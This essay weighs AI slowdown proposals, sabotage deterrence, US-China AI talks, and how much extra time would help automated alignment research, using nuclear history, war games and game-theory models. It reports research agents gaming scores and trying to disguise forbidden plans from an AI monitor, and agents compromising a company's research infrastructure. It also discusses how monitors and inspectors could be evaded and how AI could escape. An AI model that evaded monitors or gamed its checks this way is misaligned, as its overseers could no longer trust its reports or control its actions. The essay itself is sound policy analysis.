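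These pauses gave OpenAI only a short time to repair its safeguards. Later that year, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could also resume without outside approval whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a larger slowdown that might gain an extra year or two. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Evaluators can reveal a dangerous project but do not by themselves delay one.

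A slowdown of a year or two would be difficult under Amodei's condition that democracies slow down only by as much as their lead allows. It would exceed the American lead, so it would need China's cooperation.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI in September, during trade negotiations in New York led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

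The talks had modest aims. Bessent said in November that they would let the two sides share AI testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

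The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the testing methods or the alert channel has gone beyond planning.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders disagreed about regulation. Xi called for AI to remain under human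 control, while Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump did tell Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he gave no details (Frudd).

These understandings would not slow the development of AI. Bessent presented the military agreement as separate from the competition, and said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The talks might still reduce the risk of war by making either government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

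### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

MAIM's defenders, who doubt that governments will honor a halt or accept inspections without pressure, can say that 2026 went much as they would have expected. After a summer of alarming incidents and three friendly summits, the United States and China had planned an alert channel and made a spoken promise, but had not agreed to any inspections. But neither had threatened the other's AI projects, so the year does not show whether threats would have achieved more.

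Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's three authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, does not seem to think a standoff has begun to hold AI back. On 22 November he warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", as quoted by VOA.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that threats bring inspections. Iraq readmitted United Nations weapons inspectors in November 2002 because the United States was threatening to invade. But the United States invaded four months later anyway, before the inspectors had finished their work and although they had found no stockpiles. A threat can get inspectors admitted without persuading the government that made it to believe what they report. Most countries that accept nuclear inspections do so under a treaty that promises them help with civilian nuclear power, and the MIRI researchers offer access to AI in much the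 same way. This bargain suits countries with little AI of their own better than it suits China or the United States, which would give up more than they received.

An agreed halt also needs a way to respond to cheating. Sanctions might work on a small country, but there is no authority above the two superpowers. The mildest effective response would be for the other side to resume its own development. In many arms treaties, each side keeps to the limits because it expects the other to abandon them otherwise. As in a sabotage standoff, whether this works depends on the breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. If that took two years, the other side could restart its work and lose little. If an intelligence recursion needed only three months, restarting would be useless and the only remedy would be to disable the project, so the halt would depend on the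 same ability to attack as MAIM.

If the two governments consented to a limit, they would agree in advance where the line was, and inspectors would report violations, so neither would have to rely on spies and guesswork. Critics consider unclear lines and unreliable detection MAIM's weakest points. Each government would also have stopped its own companies, which would remove much of the other's reason to race. If one did attack, it would be enforcing a rule that its victim had accepted, and other countries would be more likely to see it that way.

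The MIRI proposal in effect combines an agreement between the strongest states with something close to a sabotage regime for the others. If Russia refused to sign, for example, it would face a demand to stop and a coalition able to make it stop. The coalition would be stronger than any single state making such a threat, and Russia would have less reason to doubt its threat.

One government can start a standoff by announcing what it is prepared to attack, but a halt needs at least two governments to agree. In November 2026, both were still trying to get ahead.

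## What the extra time would be worth for alignment

If the threats stalled AI progress for several years without a war, alignment researchers would gain time. They would achieve much more each year with help from capable AI systems than without it, so the value of the stall would depend largely on how capable AI systems had become before it began.

### Three places for the ceiling

If AI progress were capped below the alignment window, people would have to do nearly all of the alignment work at their usual speed, which Carlsmith thinks would take a very long time if alignment is hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use such a pause to raise human intelligence until people were smart enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it means altering biological brains, since the enhanced people would still think at a human pace, and he doubts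 that a pause could last for decades.

A ceiling inside the window would give researchers the same years to work with AI that could help them a great deal, but one above it would come too late, because the dangerous system would already exist.

An invented example shows how much the ceiling's position matters. Here, "one year of work" means the alignment work that people do in a year without AI. Suppose that AI inside the window triples that pace, and that the window lasts one year if nothing slows progress. Researchers then get 3 years of work done before the danger arrives. If a ceiling inside the window holds for four years, the stall adds 4 × 3 = 12 years of work. If the ceiling sits lower, where AI speeds up research by only 30%, a four-year stall adds 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years of work, and the window is still to come.

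| Where progress stalls | Work done during the stall | Work done in the one-year window | Total before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Below the window | 5.2 | 3 | 8.2 |
| Inside the window | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Above the window | 0 in time to help | 3 | 3 |

The low ceiling more than doubles the amount of alignment work, and the ceiling inside the window multiplies it by five. These totals overstate the value of long stalls because they treat every year of work as equally useful. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

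Hendrycks and Khoja would put the ceiling at the recursion. AI capable of the recursion could probably also do alignment research without people, so this ceiling would be near the top of the window. Research would go fastest there, but a small misjudgement could put the ceiling above the window, where the stall would not help alignment.

### What AI can already do

Tripling the pace is an assumption, and experiments from 2026 suggest that AI could do it for some kinds of alignment work but is far from doing it for others.

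The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that try to train bad behaviour out of other models. The agents worked on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor that rejected forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on several tests of the failure, and the agents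 compared scores and tried again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains held on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after submitting them. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

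In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

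In all of these experiments, the agents had a score to improve. Alignment research must also handle failures that nobody has thought to test for and failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. The researchers expect slower progress on these, and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheat became a reported result, though these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

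Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the rest of the work is harder to automate. Reviewers can't reliably tell whether an answer is right when a task is vague and hard to supervise, so training an agent to win their approval may not teach it to answer correctly. They expect AI research on such tasks to contain more undetected, systematic errors than human research does. A thousand copies of a model that share a blind spot cannot correct one another, and developers might release a misaligned system because flawed research had led them to believe it was safe. The remaining options are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or to give people better ways to check hard tasks, for example by splitting them into parts. Nobody has yet made either work reliably, and a stall would give researchers time to try.

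Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no numerical score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, which bears directly on alignment. The agent's paper on that question scored 2 out of 6 and the other, on detecting when a model meets unfamiliar data, scored 1, both clear rejections.

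Apart from a bug in the software that ran them, the agents handled the engineering themselves, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after small tests, and when AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one test.

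OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents are consistent with this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research division were putting in 3.1 working days for each human working day. But more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their work.

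The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. AI would have to take over about 23% of the work to make research 30% faster, and two-thirds of it to triple the speed. AI can now do much of the coding and much of the search for ways to fix known failures, but people still have to choose the questions, decide what the results mean and notice when an approach has failed.

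Redwood Research roughly estimated that AI had made Anthropic's staff 1.55 times as productive, which corresponds to a share of about 35%. The estimate covers all kinds of work, not just alignment. At that pace, a four-year stall would give 6.2 years of work, about half as much as at the tripled pace. Developers could build better tools around the models they already had, but a ceiling set now would make it harder to give those models better judgement.

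### Alignment work that looks like a recursion

An AI workforce large enough to greatly speed up alignment research could itself cross the red line. A company that wanted to solve alignment quickly would assemble much the same AI workforce as one that wanted to start a recursion. A rival watching from outside would see the same buildings drawing the same power. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, so the software might be the same too.

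The two fleets would also do similar daily work. Chen and colleagues had agents adjust a model's training to improve its scores on tests of deception or bias. Kirgis and colleagues list a benchmark called PostTrainBench, in which agents adjust a small model's training to improve its scores on question answering. The first is alignment research and the second is capability research, but they differ mainly in which test scores the agents are trying to improve. The trial with Claude Sonnet 5 would look especially suspicious to a foreign government, because an AI system was helping to train a model more capable than itself.

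Some alignment research also advances capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was developed partly to align AI and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially successful. A technique that made AI researchers more careful and honest would also help them do capability research.

Inspectors inside a data centre would have more evidence, and could start with the size of the training runs. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, half an hour on one chip comes to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. All 1,601 methods that Anthropic's agents tried would come to about 3 × 10²¹, not counting the computing that ran the agents. That is below 10²², where MIRI's proposed treaty would start to require approval. A limit on training runs would therefore not restrict this kind of alignment research. However, it would also permit small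 experiments on capability, and alignment work on the strongest models would need larger runs.

Inspectors could also look at what the agents were trying to improve. The Anthropic experiment disqualified any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. An inspected project could also have an upper limit on such scores, to rule out methods that made the model much more capable. The limit would catch only gains in the abilities that the tests measured.

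Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could read a project's code and commands on site, but their proposal includes no test for telling alignment research from capability research. The monitor in Anthropic's experiment did a similar job for a company that wanted it to succeed, and a few agents still tried to trick it. A government hiding a project would try much harder. Both governments would also have to trust the AI inspector in cases they could not check themselves, so the inspector would already need some of the alignment that the research is supposed to achieve.

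Keeping people in charge might avoid the problem for a while. The proposed red line is *fully autonomous* research, so it would permit a fleet of agents that people direct. While agents still need human judgement, the rule would do little to slow research. If people kept a fifth of the work, research could still go up to five times as fast. The rule would begin to slow alignment research more seriously once AI could do it alone, perhaps not long before AI became dangerous. But a foreign government cannot easily see how closely people are directing a project. The change inside Anthropic in 2026, for example, was rapid and invisible from outside.

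If governments could not tell the two kinds of research apart, cautious companies might avoid running large alignment fleets. Their researchers would then work as slowly as under the low ceiling, even though better AI was available. If rivals tolerated anything called alignment research, a state could hide a recursion behind the label. Carlsmith argues that any system of restraint relying on automated alignment research has to make room for it, including enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable AI. Governments could write such an exemption into an agreement and decide together what it covered. A government that relied on threats could announce an exemption, but it would have to guess who was abusing it.

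### What sabotage and secrecy would do to the research

Even a successful standoff would probably involve some covert sabotage, which is especially harmful to alignment research. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without bugs, which gives a saboteur cover. When a model behaves surprisingly, for example by lying in a test, alignment researchers need to know whether its training taught it to do so, and possible tampering gives them another explanation to rule out.

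Sabotage does more harm when AI does the research. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, monitored the code and reviewed suspected cheating. A saboteur who corrupted that model could have corrupted both the research and the checks on it. Developers could use a different model for each job, but a state that can reach one of a company's models can probably reach the others.

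If checking for tampering slowed research inside the window from three times the human pace to twice, the four-year stall would yield 8 years of work instead of 12. At one and a half times, it would yield 6, still twice the 3 years available without a ceiling. The slowdown would therefore have to be severe to cancel the benefit. Corrupted results are more dangerous than slower research, because a false finding that a system is safe could lead a developer to release it.

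A standoff would also make researchers more secretive. An experiment by Chen and colleagues offers weak evidence that sharing helps research. When they removed the forum where agents read one another's results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. Without the initial survey of published work, they achieved 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on a single failure, but the results fit the usual experience of human scientists. The team also published its code and tests, which a company that feared sabotage might not do, since research on a model's failures can reveal how capable the model is.

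Carlsmith thinks rivals could manage to share safety research, although doing so sometimes gives away trade secrets. He thinks it would be harder to decide when anyone may move on to more powerful AI. To show that its next system is safe, a developer may have to reveal a great deal about how the system works. A company can reveal this to its own government's regulator, but the United States would assume that anything it told an international body with Chinese staff would soon reach Beijing. Supporters of a sabotage standoff would face this problem too, because they expect the standoff to end in a jointly supervised recursion, which would need some such approval.

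Companies would also divert people and computing power to security. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. Tighter rules on staff could be more disruptive. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They advise against excluding these researchers, but a frightened government might exclude them anyway, in which case alignment teams would lose people too. Some security work helps alignment, because the monitoring and isolation that keep hackers out also make it harder for an AI system to escape.

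### Whether developers would spend the time on alignment

If an AI company could not build a stronger model, its researchers would find other things to do. OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training runs that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra had lost. OpenAI has not reported how much of that went to alignment, but it did report that most Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing improvements in safety and security.

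The two periods suggest that a company spends heavily on safety when it needs safeguards to resume work, but otherwise uses its spare chips for whatever looks most valuable. Carlsmith favours a form of restraint that relies on the need to resume work, in which developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before continuing. A sabotage standoff gives developers no such incentive, because rivals fear a superintelligence that obeys its owner as well as one that escapes, so proof of alignment would not remove the threat.

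Companies and governments would still have other reasons to work on alignment. Customers dislike AI that invents facts or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, and companies that could not offer a much more capable model could still compete by offering a more reliable one. Governments would want dependable AI in their armed forces. These are reasons to fix failures that users notice. They give much less reason to work on the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which a system behaves well only as long as people can check it.

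The value of the extra time would also depend on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. Carlsmith imagines a country that runs a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and only a 10% risk if both go slowly. A government that believed these figures could want to go slowly whenever its rival did, and would want to fund alignment research, since the lower risk depends on using the time well. Threats of sabotage can restrain even a government that doesn't believe in the danger, which is their great advantage over voluntary restraint. But such a government would see little reason to spend the extra years on alignment.

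Governments could fund alignment research or require companies to set aside computing power for it. OpenAI's post recommends that discussions about the pace of AI also consider how best to use the computing power that new controls free up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules.

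### The chips that pile up

A red line at the recursion would not stop companies from buying chips. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold each year, it would be about 16 times as large after three years (2.5³). Methods would also improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, one chip would do the work of about 23 of today's chips after three years, and the two trends together would give developers about 350 times as much effective computing power. The real figure would probably be lower, because Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause reduces research, and companies would need many of the chips to serve customers. Even a tenth of that increase would create a large overhang.

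During the stall, some of these chips could run AI agents that do alignment research. Sixteen times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies of the same agent. The extra copies would help much more with work that depends on trying many methods than with work that has to wait for human judgement.

If the ceiling broke, the same chips would speed up the race. In the low-ceiling example, the window was still to come and was worth 3 years of work. If the overhang let a developer pass through it in three months instead of a year, researchers would get only 0.75 years of work done in the window, and the total would fall from 8.2 years to just under 6. That is still about twice as much as with no ceiling, but the lost work would be among the most useful, because researchers would have been studying the last models before the dangerous ones.

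Better methods would also make the ceiling harder to enforce. Carlsmith calculates that, if a leading developer paused while others kept improving their methods at the recent rate, a project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Rivals would have to watch more and more projects, so a four-year stall is a fairly optimistic assumption. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could hold AI back for at least a few years. He calls the sabotage regime "dangerously unstable", partly because countries might learn to defend their projects, though he says it may have a role.

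### What a year of delay has to achieve

Delay itself has a downside, because safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, and humanity's risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. He concludes that even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people alive today and supports a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay.

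The earlier example can show whether a stall would meet this test. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 40% with no further alignment work, and every six years of work halves it. With no ceiling, researchers do 3 years of work and the risk falls to 28%. It falls to 16% with the low ceiling and 7% with the ceiling inside the window. Compared with no ceiling, a four-year stall therefore reduces the risk by about 3 percentage points per year of stall at the low ceiling and 5 at the ceiling inside the window.

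If alignment were ten times as hard, so that halving the risk took 60 years of work, the gains would shrink to about 0.6 points a year for the low ceiling and 1.25 for the ceiling inside the window. The low ceiling would then fall within Carlsmith's range, where the case for delay depends on how much weight one gives to people alive today. These figures leave out the danger created by the standoff. Any yearly chance that it collapses into war would make delay more dangerous, and a collapse would also end the stall early.

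## What past sabotage, war games and models say about collapse

The extra time is worth less if the standoff soon breaks down, and the breakdown could itself do great damage. No state has yet held back a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it, so the evidence about how long such a threat would work comes indirectly from attacks on nuclear programmes, war games about an AI race, and mathematical models of one.

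### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Between 1960 and 1964, American officials considered several ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, including covert sabotage, air strikes and a raid by Nationalist forces from Taiwan. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against one in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

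The planning therefore did not delay the Chinese bomb. Even a well-equipped observer may know little about a rival's programme. American satellites had photographed the test site, but analysts expected a plutonium bomb, and the Chinese used enriched uranium. Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Neither superpower attacked, but the Americans held back partly because they thought they could live with a Chinese bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to be decisive would not have that reassurance.

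Iraq's nuclear programme suffered covert sabotage, then an air strike. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up parts for an Iraqi research reactor that were awaiting shipment in a warehouse near Toulon, France. Most accounts blame Israel. France repaired the parts and delivered them. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, known as Osirak, outside Baghdad. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not strike back at the time.

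Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, so the air strike achieved more than the explosion in France had. But Saddam Hussein then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, with thousands of staff instead of hundreds. The Gulf War interrupted it in 1991, before it had produced enough material for a bomb, and its size surprised the inspectors who arrived afterwards. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one, but either way it led Iraq to hide the work.

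Israel did better in Syria. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help, and Syria did not start again. Syria had a single site and depended on foreign engineers, which made its programme much easier to end than one with several sites and its own experts. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria to deny that the reactor had existed and to avoid retaliating.

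Iran's programme had both, and it has survived nearly two decades of sabotage. Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis estimates that the attack affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and went on enriching. Estimates of the delay to the programme range from a few months to about two years.

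The 2015 nuclear agreement restrained Iran more than the worm had. Under it, Iran cut its number of centrifuges and admitted inspectors, and the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2021, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to the level needed for weapons. The sabotage seems to have provoked the advance it was meant to prevent, though Iran may have wanted a reason to go ahead anyway.

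In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran openly. The United States joined nine days later and bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which was dug into a mountain so that only the heaviest American bombs had a chance of reaching it. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran then restricted inspections, so nobody outside the country could confirm where some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

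These cases give a very rough estimate of how often open attack follows covert sabotage. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor about two years after the explosion near Toulon, and bombed Iran about 16 years after Stuxnet began breaking centrifuges. That is two open attacks in about 18 years of sabotage, or 0.11 a year. With only two cases, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The sample also leaves out any undiscovered campaigns, which probably ended in open attack less often.

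### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and their attackers correctly expected to survive any retaliation. If China attacked an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one, the victim could destroy the attacker's cities. That threat should make an open attack much rarer than the attacks on Iraq and Iran suggest, and much worse if it happened.

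A delay also matters more in a race. Iran has been enriching uranium for about 20 years, and losing one of them to Stuxnet did not change its position much. Most estimates put Chinese AI six to nine months behind American AI, so delaying American AI by a year could put China ahead. A rival would gain far more from sabotaging AI than Iran's enemies gained from Stuxnet, and the victim would have a stronger reason to retaliate.

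An AI developer would probably recover from damage to its software faster than Iran recovered from the damage to its centrifuges, because it can go back to a saved copy of its model. Recovery from damage to hardware would probably be slower than Iran's, because Iran made its own centrifuges and no country makes the best AI chips without foreign suppliers.

Amazon reported that drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the 2026 war, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. It told customers to expect a prolonged recovery and advised them to move their work to other regions. So a fairly cheap weapon can put a data centre out of action for some time, though much of the work can continue elsewhere. But these were cloud sites serving many customers. A developer that lost the only site able to run its largest training job might have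 nowhere to move it.

### What players do in games

Abecassis has taken part in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly, and he describes the result as stable. He has not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledges that his sample is small.

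Intelligence Rising, a board game with a similar subject, usually has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In the game, governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. Supporters of a standoff hope the milder steps on the escalation ladder would make such attacks unnecessary.

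In another game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. Factories matter so much because they can quickly replace destroyed chips. If the stock of AI chips were growing 2.5-fold a year and missiles destroyed four-fifths of it, surviving factories would add 1.5 times the original stock over the next year, bringing the total to 1.7 times the original. Without the attack, the stock would have reached that level after about seven months, so the attack would have delayed the growth in computing power by about five months.

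RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game its researchers built to study when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. They also use it to study how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. In April the researchers described their results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it would be premature to estimate the probability of war from them.

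*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes earlier RAND sessions in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This suggests that beliefs about AGI matter a good deal, and the RAND study of preventive attack also found leaders' beliefs important.

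War games are better at revealing options that planners had overlooked than at showing how likely an outcome is. The designers decide in advance how well sabotage works, so their assumptions can determine whether a sabotaged project recovers. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders. And a game that lasts an afternoon can't show whether two governments would get used to a five-year standoff or grow more frightened of each other.

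### What the models assume

Game theorists have modelled what rational governments would do. The simplest useful model, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two identical countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents disasters such as losing control of AI.

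When one country goes slowly, the other gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating and loses *c*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so accelerating leaves the second country better off only if *c* is below 16.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff to this country if *c* = 10 | Payoff to this country if *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 60 | 60 |
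| Accelerates | Goes slowly | 66 | 51 |
| Goes slowly | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

If *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If *c* is 25, a country that expects its rival to go slowly prefers to go slowly too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so each government would need some way to be confident that the other will go slowly.

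The model does not include sabotage, but a country that expected rivals to damage its project would have less chance of winning by accelerating. If the threat raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.45, accelerating would gain only 0.05 × 80 = 4, less than the lower disaster cost of 10. Mutual restraint would then be stable even though sabotage was far from certain to succeed. This supports MAIM and partly answers critics who say that merely slowing a project deters nobody. It holds only if governments see acceleration as dangerous in itself, because if *c* were zero, even a gain of 4 would be reason enough to race.

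Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which countries choose again in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*. In each round without AGI, countries earn something from ordinary progress. In the example with *c* = 10, a country that accelerates alone has a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If countries commit to one pace until then, restraint is stable when ordinary earnings per round are more than 6 × (1 − *p*)/*p* higher from going slowly than from accelerating. This threshold is 0.67 at *p* = 0.9, when AGI is on average ten rounds away, and 6 at *p* = 0.5, when it is two rounds away.

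So restraint would get harder as AGI seemed nearer. This is the opposite of what alignment research needs, because researchers gain most from a ceiling near the top of the alignment window.

Governments could also agree to go slowly, and to speed up permanently if the other side cheats. Abraham and colleagues point out that this works only if each government can detect cheating, and they recommend ways to verify what each side is doing.

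*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage directly. In its basic game between the United States and China, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so the expected result is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the game less stable. Only when he includes a growing risk of shared disaster can the two countries find reasons to cooperate.

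Root's result agrees with what Abecassis saw in the war games, where sabotage was a routine part of the race. This should worry supporters of a standoff, who want the threat to be strong enough that states rarely have to carry it out. The models by Root and by Abraham and colleagues also differ on repeated play, which makes restraint easier to sustain under some conditions in one model but worsens competition in the other. Repetition helps only if states expect a future worth protecting, and an approaching wonder weapon makes that future less valuable to them.

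Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a more pessimistic model of a race already under way. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster would ruin winner and loser alike. Tan argues that the size of the disaster doesn't affect either side's decision, so even the threat of a very large one wouldn't persuade them to wait.

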